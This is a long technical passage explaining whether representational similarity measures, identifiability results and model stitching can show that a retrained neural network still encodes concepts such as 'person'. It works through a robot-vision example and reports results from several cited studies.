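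The spread is more surprising because these models all started from the same pretrained weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models. The models that did fairly well on the word-overlap pairs and those that failed badly were in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of weights with low training error. Small random differences had apparently led the runs to different solutions.

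Picking the run with the best score on ordinary data would not help much. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base on another sentence-pair task. The error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of the true error rate, over all inputs of that kind, was only 0.21 points. By that estimate, about 7 percent of the variance between runs reflected real differences in accuracy, and the rest came from the particular sentences in the test set. The larger BERT model was less stable, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points in the true error rate.

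### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat such results as a general problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Similarly, a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations has many solutions, and the equations provide no basis for choosing among them.

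They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data reward the wrong solution. For example, doctors had drawn ink markings around skin lesions they considered cancerous, and a network trained to diagnose such lesions came to rely heavily on the ink. Since the ink does help on such data, one would expect every run to learn to use it. With underspecification, some runs may learn the intended solution and others a shortcut.

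The vests could cause either failure. If they are easier to recognize than people, every retrained network may come to rely on them. The networks may then agree even on unfamiliar photographs, and all will miss the person in the dark coat. If vests and human shapes work equally well on the training photographs, which one a network uses may depend on chance.

To tell the two failures apart, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes a run's random choices, and gave them stress tests of behaviour that ordinary test data do not cover. If all the models do equally badly, the training data are the more likely cause. If results vary widely between models that match on ordinary data, the procedure is underspecified. They found this variation in every application they studied, including image recognition, medical imaging, language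 processing and predictions from health records.

### Predicting stress-test results from ordinary inputs

Two runs that match in accuracy could still have visibly different representations. If so, a similarity measure might reveal from ordinary data which runs will behave differently elsewhere. Ding and colleagues tested this with the 100 models from McCoy and colleagues. They recorded each model's activations on ordinary MNLI sentences and took the model with the highest accuracy on the difficult HANS pairs as the reference. For every other model, they computed two numbers:

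- how far its HANS accuracy was from the reference model's
- how far its representation was from the reference model's on the MNLI sentences

They then calculated the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They repeated this for each of BERT's 12 layers and averaged the results.

Two further experiments used networks with less in common. One tested 100 smaller BERT models, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds, on sentence pairs that require understanding antonyms or numbers. The other tested 100 image networks, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise or altered contrast.

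| What differed between the networks | Stress test | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS, word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computed |

The HANS result is encouraging because the measures detected differences in behaviour even though they were computed without any HANS sentences. CKA did worst, and the gaps between the measures were statistically significant at most layers. Ding and colleagues suggest that this may be because CKA depends on the largest components. But even a correlation of 0.57 means that the two rankings share only about a third of their variance, which is too little to predict any one network's behaviour confidently.

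In the other experiments, the measures had almost no predictive value. For the number test, the correlations at most layers were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ding and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the networks' accuracies varied less on these stress tests than on HANS, and it may be harder to account for differences in pretraining and fine-tuning at the same time. Only the HANS models shared their starting weights. The pattern matters for the robot because its engineers retrained from a new random start, as in the other experiments.

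The choice of reference also makes the test easier than the engineers' task. Ding and colleagues chose the most accurate model as the reference because two poor models with similar accuracy can make different mistakes, and so have very different representations. The engineers have to use their old network as the reference, and they don't know how well it handles inputs they have never tried.

### Reorganizing a digit-recognition network

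Ding and colleagues relied on chance differences between runs, but Bertram and colleagues deliberately created a difference in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. In a layer of 800 neurons, they identified the digit each neuron responded to most strongly. They then added a term to the training objective that made responses more similar among neurons with the same preferred digit and less similar among neurons with different ones. The neurons had each responded to several digits, but the added term produced groups of neurons that specialized in particular digits.

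They trained 20 networks with the extra term and 20 without it, and compared both groups with the ordinary networks:

| | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialists |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes score | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Overlap between the neurons used for different digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

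None of the differences in the three similarity scores was statistically significant. The overlap in the fourth row comes from an attribution method, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the network's score for each digit. This overlap fell significantly, so the networks with specialists relied on more distinct groups of neurons for different digits.

The change in attribution is strong evidence that the measures do not capture how a network distributes computation across its neurons. This is partly by design, because all three ignore rotations, even though a rotation can concentrate a signal in fewer neurons. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that nobody intended these measures to show that two networks use the same circuits. Still, a detector that reads particular neurons could fail after such a change.

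The evidence about unfamiliar inputs is much weaker. The difference on blurred digits was significant only when the researchers pooled the three strongest levels of blur. The networks with specialists were also slightly less accurate on ordinary digits, at 98.3 percent compared with 98.6. When the researchers gave the extra term five times as much weight, similarity to the original network fell from 0.98 to 0.94 on CKA and from 0.97 to 0.90 on RSA.

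Bertram and colleagues also recommend a measure that compares the distances between neurons, whereas CKA and RSA compare inputs. Two neurons are close if they respond to the inputs in similar ways. Similarity on this measure fell from 0.96 to 0.50, which confirms that the extra term reorganized the neurons as intended, but does not show that the measure predicts behaviour better than CKA does.

### Evidence in favour of Procrustes and CKA

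Procrustes distance and CKA do much better in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024), which compared 19 vision models on 20 sets of images, including silhouettes, stylized pictures, faces and flowers. For each set, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to each model's activations and compared the classifiers' answers on held-out images, for example by which images they got wrong and which classes they confused. They then checked whether pairs of models with similar representations also gave similar answers.

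| Measure | Mean correlation with similarity of behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity, a version of the linear-regression measure, is common in neuroscience, but its regression is too flexible. Bo and colleagues note that trained networks can predict the activations of untrained ones with high scores, although the two kinds of network behave very differently.

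This is good evidence for preferring Procrustes or CKA to linear predictivity when comparing models like these, but the test differs from that of Ding and colleagues. Bo and colleagues measured similarity and behaviour on the same kind of images. For example, they compared a pair's similarity on silhouettes with its behaviour on silhouettes, so they did not test whether similarity on familiar inputs predicts behaviour on unfamiliar ones. They also fitted new classifiers to each set of images, whereas the robot keeps its old readout.

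The models also varied widely, and included convolutional networks, transformers and untrained networks with random weights. Procrustes distance and the measures of behaviour both separated trained from untrained models especially well, which must have raised the correlation. Bo and colleagues say they did not fully explore finer differences, such as those between random initializations.

### The ReSi benchmark

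*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a broader comparison of 24 similarity measures, using 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, texts and graphs (such as papers linked by citations). No measure was best overall. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half, and a version of mutual nearest neighbours did best on images.

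One of the six tests measured whether similarity tracked differences in test-set accuracy among ten models that differed only in their random seed. CKA's correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.66 for language models, depending on the model and dataset, and from −0.17 to 0.27 for graphs. The measures therefore did not reliably rank differences between seeds even on familiar inputs.

Accuracy is a crude measure of behaviour, however, because it ignores which mistakes a model makes. A second test compared the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. For BERT models judging film reviews, CKA's correlation with behaviour rose from −0.06 under the accuracy test to 0.48 under this one. Some of the weak results in such benchmarks may therefore come from how behaviour was measured.

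Similarity measures often did better in two other tests, which used networks deliberately trained in different ways. In one, researchers added a coloured dot to every training image. The colour always indicated the correct class for one group of networks, did so less reliably for a second group, and was random for a third. The researchers then showed all the networks images with random dots and checked whether each measure rated networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups. A perfect score was 1, and a random ranking would score about 0.29. CKA and Procrustes both scored 1.00 for ResNet-18, an image network, but only 0.38 and 0.43 for BERT on film reviews, where an extra word-like token indicated the answer.

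The random dots were essential to this test because the measures can detect that networks rely on different features only if the comparison includes inputs in which those features don't occur together.

The other test is closer to predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained image networks with different amounts of added noise and compared them on clean images. For ResNet-18, CKA scored 0.90 and Procrustes 0.71, again with about 0.29 expected by chance. Training for robustness to noise had evidently left differences that the measures could detect on clean images. But the researchers had kept only groups with clearly different accuracy on clean images, so accuracy alone would have largely distinguished them.

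### Large differences are easier to predict

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies differ in which models they compare and what counts as behaviour. A simple calculation shows how much the choice of models matters. Suppose the distance between two representations is the sum of a part that reflects the difference in behaviour, with variance *S* across pairs of models, and an unrelated part with variance *N*. The correlation between distance and behaviour is then

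√(*S* / (*S* + *N*))

If *S* and *N* are equal, the correlation is 0.71, about what Bo and colleagues found for Procrustes distance. If the models' behaviour varies only a tenth as much, *S* falls to a hundredth of its value and the correlation drops to 0.10, even though the measure is no worse. In practice *N* would probably change too, so this is only an illustration. But it fits the drop in correlation that Ding and colleagues found between HANS, where accuracies varied enormously, and the other stress tests.

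Two training runs with the same design and similar data are hard to compare with any similarity measure. A very low score may still reveal a failed training run, but a high score on ordinary photographs is weak evidence that the new network will treat an unfamiliar input, such as a person in a dark coat, as the old one did.

The engineers can get better evidence by testing the networks on unusual inputs. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that would suit the robot. The engineers could measure accuracy separately for people in different clothing, try photographs from another camera, or edit the vest out of a photograph and check whether the "person" score changes. They could also add these photographs to the similarity comparison, so that both matrices have rows for them.

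It would be worth repeating the stress tests on several retrained networks, each with its own readout fitted to the same ordinary photographs. If some networks detect the person in the dark coat and others don't, the training photographs don't determine the result, and the next retrained network could succeed or fail.

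## When equal performance does and does not fix the representation

The robot's new network classifies images as well as the old one. If equally good networks had to encode images in the same way, the engineers could skip the similarity scores and compare accuracy. Whether equal performance forces equal representations depends on whether "equal performance" means the same accuracy, nearly the same probability for every answer, or exactly the same probabilities on every input. Only exactly equal probabilities give a strong guarantee about the representations, and even that guarantee is incomplete.

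### Exactly equal outputs

A statistical model is identifiable if only one setting of its parameters can produce its probabilities. Neural networks fail this test, because swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the output. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove a weaker version for a large class of networks that includes many image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2. In these networks, the last layer before the output turns an input *x* into *M* activations, *f*(*x*). Each possible answer *y* has its own list of *M* weights, *g*(*y*), called its output vector. The probability of an answer is

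*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*′))

where the sum runs over all answers *y*′. Dividing the probability of one answer *a* by that of another answer *b* cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [*p*(*a* | *x*) / *p*(*b* | *x*)] = (*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*)) · *f*(*x*)

A second network with the same probabilities has the same left-hand side, so its right-hand side must match too. Each pair of answers therefore gives one equation linking the activations of the two networks. With *M* pairs whose differences *g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*) are linearly independent, there are enough equations to solve for all *M* activations. If *L* and *L*′ are the matrices with these differences as columns, then

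*Lᵀf*(*x*) = *L*′*ᵀf*′(*x*), so *f*(*x*) = (*Lᵀ*)⁻¹*L*′*ᵀf*′(*x*)

The output vectors don't depend on the input, so a single invertible linear map turns the new network's last layer into the old one's for every input.

The proof requires *M* independent differences in both networks, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. Meeting it takes at least *M* + 1 possible answers. A layer of two neurons, for example, needs three answers whose output vectors do not lie on one line. GPT-2 meets the condition, with about 50,000 possible tokens and, in its smallest version, 768 neurons in the last layer, but an image classifier with 512 neurons in that layer and ten classes does not.

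Where the condition holds, for any weighted sum that extracts a concept from the old layer, some set of weights on the new layer gives exactly the same scores. This is true even on unfamiliar inputs, as long as the two networks' probabilities agree there too. The old weights will usually fail on the new layer, though, because the map between the layers can be any invertible mixing of neurons. CCA between the two layers is 1, while CKA can be much lower.

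Real networks never match exactly, so Roeder and colleagues measured how close they come. They trained pairs of small networks to take a patch from the top half of a photograph and pick out the patch from its bottom half. The networks' representations became more linearly similar with more training data and more hidden neurons. Among four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were more alike than three earlier layers. The theorem does not cover the earlier layers, and it does not strictly cover the last layers either, since the four models differ in width and predictions.

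### What the theorem leaves out

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal width. Two networks with identical probabilities are then guaranteed to match linearly only in the part of the last layer that affects the output. With ten classes, the differences between output vectors span at most nine dimensions, so in a layer of 512 neurons at least 503 dimensions have no effect on the probabilities. If "person" is not one of the ten classes, its direction could lie within those 503 dimensions. The old and new networks could then give identical probabilities for every photograph even though only one of them encodes people.

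Models with the same outputs are more likely to share a linear representation of a concept if they can answer questions about it. Marconato and colleagues consider texts followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" In some language models, a weighted sum of the activations for the text alone separates texts where the model would answer yes from those where it would answer no. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, if one model has this linear property, so does every model with the same next-token probabilities.

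Engineers often attach detectors to earlier layers, and for these a guarantee needs further assumptions. Nelson and colleagues prove one for networks with matching outputs whose later layers barely distort distances. If those layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + *L*, the earlier layers of two training runs match up to a rotation, with an error proportional to

√(2*L* + *L*²)

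The match is perfect with no distortion, but the error grows quickly, because the square root is already 0.14 at 1 percent distortion and 0.46 at 10 percent. In experiments with small networks that compress and reconstruct handwritten digits, less distortion produced closer matches. But Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, and a classifier seems unlikely to meet it. A classifier must give nearly the same answer for very different photographs of a person, so it has to shrink the distances between them a great deal.

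Without such a condition, the earlier layers can differ completely. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's behaviour on every possible input. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from ordinary gradient descent with the finished skull as its target. Each hidden neuron's activations also form a picture, and these pictures look radically different in the two networks. The evolved network has largely separate parts for separate features, while the trained one spreads each feature over disconnected pieces and mixes it with others. The comparison shows that even perfect agreement on all inputs can leave the hidden layers undetermined,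 but it is weak evidence of how far two runs of the same training method would diverge, because it uses a toy task and two very different search methods.

### Nearly equal outputs

One might expect nearly equal probabilities to imply nearly linear agreement between the last layers. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that this depends on how one measures "nearly". The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each input it is

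Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) log [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*′(*y* | *x*)]

summed over the answers and then averaged over inputs. It is zero only if the probabilities are equal. Because each term is multiplied by *p*(*y* | *x*), answers that the first network considers very unlikely hardly count.

The proof uses this to construct two networks. In the first, all output vectors have the same length ρ but different directions, and each input's activations are closest in direction to the correct answer's vector. The second network uses the same output vectors but assigns them to different answers. Each cluster of inputs moves with its answer's vector and keeps the same angle to it, so both networks give the same top answer. With a suitable reassignment, clusters that were neighbours end up far apart, and no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other.

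At this point the two networks still assign different probabilities to the wrong answers. Now make all the output vectors longer and leave the activations as they are. For activations of length 1, the probability of the top answer is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−ρ · gap))

where each gap is the amount by which the top answer's cosine with the activations exceeds a rival's. With a single rival and a gap of 0.5, this probability is 0.82 at ρ = 3 and 0.9999 at ρ = 18. Both networks become almost certain of the same answer, and the KL divergence tends to zero. The activations never moved, so they are as far from a linear match as before. Nielsen and colleagues calculated the following values for one such pair:

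| Length of output vectors, ρ | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The same construction can bring both networks' training loss arbitrarily close to zero, so low loss does not guarantee similar representations.

Something similar happens in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a last layer of only two neurons so they could plot it. In one network, the truck cluster lay between the automobiles and the ships, but in a retrained copy it lay between the automobiles and the horses. The test losses were almost the same, at 1.19 and 1.18, but mean CCA was only 0.55. Networks can therefore perform equally well yet differ in both their probabilities and their representations. This pair does not illustrate the theorem, because the KL divergence between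 the two networks was about 1.1, which is not small. Two neurons also leave little room for ten clusters, so the clusters might keep the same neighbours more consistently in a wider layer.

### Distances that do limit the difference

The 2025 paper proposes a stricter distance, the log-likelihood variance distance, which counts the unlikely answers that KL divergence ignores. It uses the logarithms of the probabilities. When an answer's probability falls from one in a million to one in a billion, it barely changes in absolute terms, but its natural logarithm falls by 6.9. The distance rescales each network's log-probabilities and measures how much the differences between the networks vary across inputs and across answers. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2*M*ε, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match up to certain linear changes. In the constructed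 pairs, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence approached zero.

The guarantee is too weak for most practical purposes. It is informative only if ε is below 1/(2*M*), which is 0.25 for two neurons and about 0.001 for 512. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. On artificial data, however, networks with wider hidden layers had closer distributions and more similar representations, even where the bound was uninformative.

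Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, obtain a simpler result. A logit is the score *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*) that the network computes for an answer before converting it into a probability. Take *d*² to be the average squared distance between the two networks' lists of logits, after centering each list. Then

mean CCA ≥ 1 − *d*² / (*M*μ)

where μ is the variance of the first network's logits along the weakest of the *M* directions they use. A weak direction makes the guarantee weaker for the whole layer. A small KL divergence does limit *d*² if no answer's probability ever falls below some minimum, but the limit is very loose. With a minimum of one in ten thousand, a KL divergence of 0.001 still allows *d*² to be about 3,400.

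The choice between the two distances had a large effect on how well networks represented concepts in an experiment with pictures of birds. Nielsen and colleagues trained teacher networks with a last layer of ten neurons, using labels for 33 classes of birds and for 33 attributes such as the colour of the crest. They then trained student networks to imitate the teachers' outputs, some by minimizing KL divergence and others by minimizing the difference in logits. They tested how well a linear classifier could recover the attributes from each network's last layer.

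| Network | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy on attributes | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit difference | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit difference | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The students trained with KL divergence classified birds slightly better than their teachers, yet the attributes were almost gone from their last layer. Guessing would have been right 3 percent of the time. For the robot, this is the most worrying result so far, because the standard training loss for classifiers differs from a KL divergence only by a constant. Retraining a network on class labels therefore gives no better guarantee about other concepts than training these students did. A layer of ten neurons has little room for anything the training loss does not reward, and a wider one might have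 kept more.

The other students had a mean CCA of 0.99 with the teacher, but their accuracy on the attributes still fell by 17 to 20 percentage points. Nielsen and colleagues point out that copying logits also has a drawback, since a teacher's scores for very unlikely answers may be mostly noise, which the student then learns.

### An elephant in the hidden layer

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses networks with two sets of weights and no nonlinear step, which are simple enough to solve completely. The hidden layer is *W*₁*x* and the output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Only the product *W*₂*W*₁ affects the output, so *W*₂ can undo any invertible mixing of the hidden neurons. The hidden layer can also carry information about the input that is irrelevant to the task, as long as *W*₂ cancels it. Braun and colleagues derive a formula for every pair of weight matrices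 that fits the training data as well as possible, and these pairs allow almost any arrangement of the inputs in the hidden layer.

In one example, a network learns the positions of several items in a hierarchy, such as a family tree of concepts. One perfect solution arranges the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant, so the similarity matrix (the kernel matrix of the hidden layer) has a clear structure unrelated to the hierarchy. Conversely, changing only *W*₂ changes the network's function but leaves the hidden layer unchanged, so two networks can have a CKA of 1 and compute different functions.

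Fewer representations are possible if the network must also minimize the sum of its squared weights. Consider a network with one neuron per layer, where the hidden activation is *ax*, the output is *bax*, and the task requires *ab* = 4. The choices *a* = 2, *b* = 2 and *a* = 8, *b* = 0.5 give the same output, but the sum of squared weights is 8 for the first and 64.25 for the second. The sum is smallest when *a* and *b* are both 2 or both −2. In larger networks, too, minimizing the squared weights fixes how strongly the hidden layer represents each part of the task, so the representation can vary only by a rotation or reflection. Braun and colleagues prove that the training data then determine the similarity matrix completely. They call such representations task-specific.

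Minimizing the squared hidden activations together with the squared weights of *W*₂ also gives a unique similarity matrix, but generally a different one. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore score below 1 on RSA if each minimizes a different penalty.

### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Requiring robustness to noisy inputs does not push a network towards an economical solution. In the one-neuron example, noise added to *x* reaches the output multiplied by *ab*, which is 4 for every solution. Braun and colleagues prove the general version, in which the extra error depends only on the product *W*₂*W*₁. Robustness can therefore favour some functions over others, but not one hidden-layer implementation of the same function over another. Error on a second set of data also depends only on the function, so a network that does well on new inputs may still have an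 arbitrary hidden representation, as in the elephant example.

With noise in the weights, by contrast, an error in *b* is multiplied by the hidden activation *ax*, and an error in *a* is multiplied by *b*. For inputs of variance 1 and equal noise in both weights, the extra error therefore grows with *a*² + *b*², and *a* = *b* = 2 is the most robust choice. In the general case, with suitably scaled noise, the extra error depends on the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared weights of *W*₂. Only solutions that minimize this sum are the most robust, and they all have the same similarity matrix.

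Nonlinear networks can also change their hidden representations without changing their predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits, then altered the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same class for every image in the training set. They also made changes that preserve the output exactly, such as duplicating neurons and halving their outgoing weights, or adding neurons with no outgoing weights. Networks altered in these ways generally lost accuracy faster than the original when noise was added to the weights.

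Ordinary training would not produce a similarity matrix that looks like an elephant. Before the alterations, the digit network had been trained in the ordinary way from small initial weights, and its similarity matrix reflected the classes. Gradient descent seems to favour solutions with small weights, and many engineers add an explicit penalty on large ones. This plausibly explains why retrained networks often resemble one another, but it makes the resemblance a product of the training method. Changing the initialization or the penalty could weaken the resemblance without affecting accuracy.

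Even when the similarity matrix is unique, a decoder fitted to the hidden layer can stop working after the weights change, because the hidden layer can still rotate. Braun and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to a hidden layer, then moved the network through a random series of weight settings that all solved the task equally well. The decoder's error rose rapidly, although the network's output never changed.

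### Natural latents

None of these results addresses whether the shared representation is right. Nelson and colleagues distinguish statistical identifiability, where training runs agree with one another, from structural identifiability, where they recover the factors that produced the data. If engineers wanted two networks to encode people but both encoded high-visibility vests instead, the networks would have statistical but not structural identifiability.

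Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for concepts that the structure of the world itself forces different models to share. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each agent explains them with its own latent variables, which are quantities that it infers but does not observe. The question is when the first agent can be sure that its latent is a function of the second agent's latents, without knowing what those are. Two conditions are enough:

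- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.
- **Redundancy:** *X*₁ alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is *X*₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example, with two well-separated chunks of the gas as the observables. Measuring either chunk gives the temperature almost exactly. Given the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk provide practically no information about those in the other.

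The guarantee assumes that the second agent's latents also satisfy mediation, so those latents must account for everything that *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common. Redundancy makes the first agent's latent part of what *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common, so the second agent's latents must determine it. Redundancy is also necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible second agent. The second agent could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as its latent, so the first agent's latent has to be a function of each of them separately.

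For the robot, take *X*₁ and *X*₂ to be simultaneous pictures from two cameras at opposite ends of an aisle. Redundancy requires each picture on its own to show whether a person is there. This fails when a shelf hides the person from one camera. Mediation is harder to satisfy, because even if we know that a person is present, we can still infer a lot about one picture from the other, such as the lighting, the colour of the person's coat and what is on the shelves. "Person" is therefore not a natural latent for these two pictures.

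However, the argument for the guarantee needs only redundancy for the concept itself and mediation for the other agent's latents. "Person" would have a counterpart in the new network if each picture reveals whether someone is there and the new network's latents together account for everything the two pictures share. A network trained to predict one camera's picture from the other's might come close to this. A classifier need not, because it can discard whatever its classes do not depend on. Both networks would also have to make the same predictions about the pictures, which is doubtful after retraining on new data. Even then, the counterpart is only some function of the new latents. It may not be a weighted sum, and it may be too complicated for any practical readout to compute.

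The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are slightly violated, with the errors measured in bits (a fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty). Once the other agent's latents are known, the remaining uncertainty about the concept is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. Given one batch, the average uncertainty about the other's majority is 0.058 bits, so given the coin's bias, the uncertainty about the majority is at most about 0.12 bits.

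For the robot, the same calculation again depends on how rare people are. Suppose mediation holds exactly and each picture reveals a person's presence or absence with 99 percent accuracy. If half of the pictures show someone, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit and, by the theorem, at most 0.16 bits remain. If only 2 percent do, the initial uncertainty is 0.14 bits and up to 0.06 bits may remain, which is more than 40 percent of it.

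## Substituting one network's layer into another

Even when a retrained network must contain some counterpart of "person", components built for the old network may be unable to use it. Stitching tests this by passing the output of one network's layer through a small trained map into the later layers of another. If the combined network still classifies well, the layer's output contains what those later layers need for the task.

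### How stitching works

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. The robot's engineers would use it as follows:

1. Freeze both networks, so that none of their weights can change.
2. Keep the new network up to the chosen layer. This part is the sender.
3. Keep the old network's layers after the corresponding point. This part is the receiver.
4. Put a small map between the two, usually a linear map plus a constant.
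5. Train only the map, on labelled photographs, until the combined network classifies them as well as it can.
6. Measure its accuracy on held-out photographs and divide by the old network's own accuracy.

The map has to be weak, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, checked for this by stitching trained networks to untrained ones with random weights. Accuracy was mostly low, so their maps could not learn the task alone.

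Stitching gives each direction weight according to its effect on the later layers, whereas CKA weights it by its variance. CKA stayed at 0.998 when the robot's layer lost its person signal, but the stitched network will fail on photographs of people if the old network's later layers use that signal to recognize them. A large shift in a direction that the later layers ignore doesn't reduce the stitched network's accuracy, although it can push CKA almost to zero.

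But stitching does not test whether an old readout works unchanged. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) prove in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* that if the receiver is a single linear layer, the stitched network's error equals that of the best linear readout of the sender. This is because the map and the layer merge into one weighted sum. The robot's "person" readout is such a layer, so stitching the new network to it amounts to fitting a new probe.

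### Stitching loss as usable information

Mutual information counts everything a layer reveals about the correct class, however hard it is to extract. Usable information counts only what a reader of limited power can extract. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, show that stitching measures a quantity of this kind. Their reader consists of the receiver's later layers, with or without one of the permitted maps in front. The usable information that the receiver's own layer offers beyond the sender's is then

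lowest loss of the stitched network − loss of the receiver's original network

or zero if the difference is negative. Suppose the old network has a loss of 0.30 on its own and 0.42 when the new network's layer replaces its own. The old layer then offers this reader 0.12 more information about the classes than the new layer does, in the units of the loss.

That comparison would miss anything the new layer encodes and the old one doesn't, so the test must run in both directions. Suppose the task is to sort photographs into four equally common classes, by day or night and with or without a person. The old layer encodes both properties, and the old network is always right. The new layer encodes only lighting, and the new network is right half the time. Stitching the old layer into the new network's later layers gives 50 percent accuracy, the same as the new network alone, so the ratio is 1. Stitching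 the new layer into the old network's later layers lowers accuracy from 100 to 50 percent, so the ratio is 0.5. Almudévar and Ortega use the lower ratio as the score. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers and found that the two directions often gave very different results.

Two layers are representationally similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input. When readers are limited to certain maps, a permitted map must reconstruct each layer perfectly from the other. This guarantees functional similarity on every task that depends only on the input, because the receiving network gets exactly the activations its own layer would have produced.

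Stitching can succeed even when two networks do not encode all the same information, because a task may need only part of it. Almudévar and Ortega showed this with CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes of photographs form 20 broader groups. With few exceptions, pairs of layers were at least as interchangeable for the 20 groups as for the 100 classes. Two networks can therefore encode the broad groups similarly and the finer distinctions differently. If the robot's network sorts photographs into classes that do not depend on whether a person is present, successful stitching gives no assurance about "person".

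### When the match is only approximate

Almudévar and Ortega's theorem shows that exact representational similarity preserves every concept, but it does not cover high but inexact similarity. They note that "similarity" in the theorem means perfect equivalence, and real scores fall short of that.

For imperfect matches, they measured how much of each layer's variance a map from the other layer could explain, and took the lower value. They counted a stitched network as successful if it kept more than 95 percent of the receiver's accuracy. As the share of explained variance approached 1, so did the probability of success. This is good evidence about overall accuracy, at least for the kinds of image classifiers they tested, which did not include transformers.

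The robot example shows why the result does not apply to a single concept. The robot's four directions have a total variance of 17.5, of which "person" has 0.5. If retraining replaces that signal with an unrelated one, each layer still explains 97 percent of the other's variance. If 2 percent of the photographs show people, a stitched network that got all of those wrong and did as well as before on the rest would keep about 98 percent of its accuracy and pass the 95 percent test.

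Insulla and colleagues do prove a bound for imperfect matches. It uses squared error and can be written as

stitched error ≤ (√*R* + κ√*A*)²

*R* is the receiver's original error, and *A* is the average squared error left when the best linear map predicts the receiver's layer from the sender's. The constant κ is the largest factor by which the receiver's later layers can stretch the distance between two sets of activations. The bound is useful for errors averaged over a whole task, but it can hold even when a weak concept is lost. If *R* = 0 and retraining destroys only the person signal, then *A* = 0.5 and the bound is 0.5κ². A score that multiplies the person direction by κ has a variance of 0.5κ², so the bound would hold even if the entire score were lost.

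### Stitching distant layers

Hernandez and colleagues trained 16 small ResNets, with 10 to 18 layers each, on CIFAR-10 and stitched every residual block of each network into every block of every other. Stitching worked well whenever the sender's layer came at the same relative depth as the receiver's or later, even if the two were far apart. The researchers had expected a layer to fit best into the corresponding position in another network and poorly into distant ones, as it should if good stitching required similar representations.

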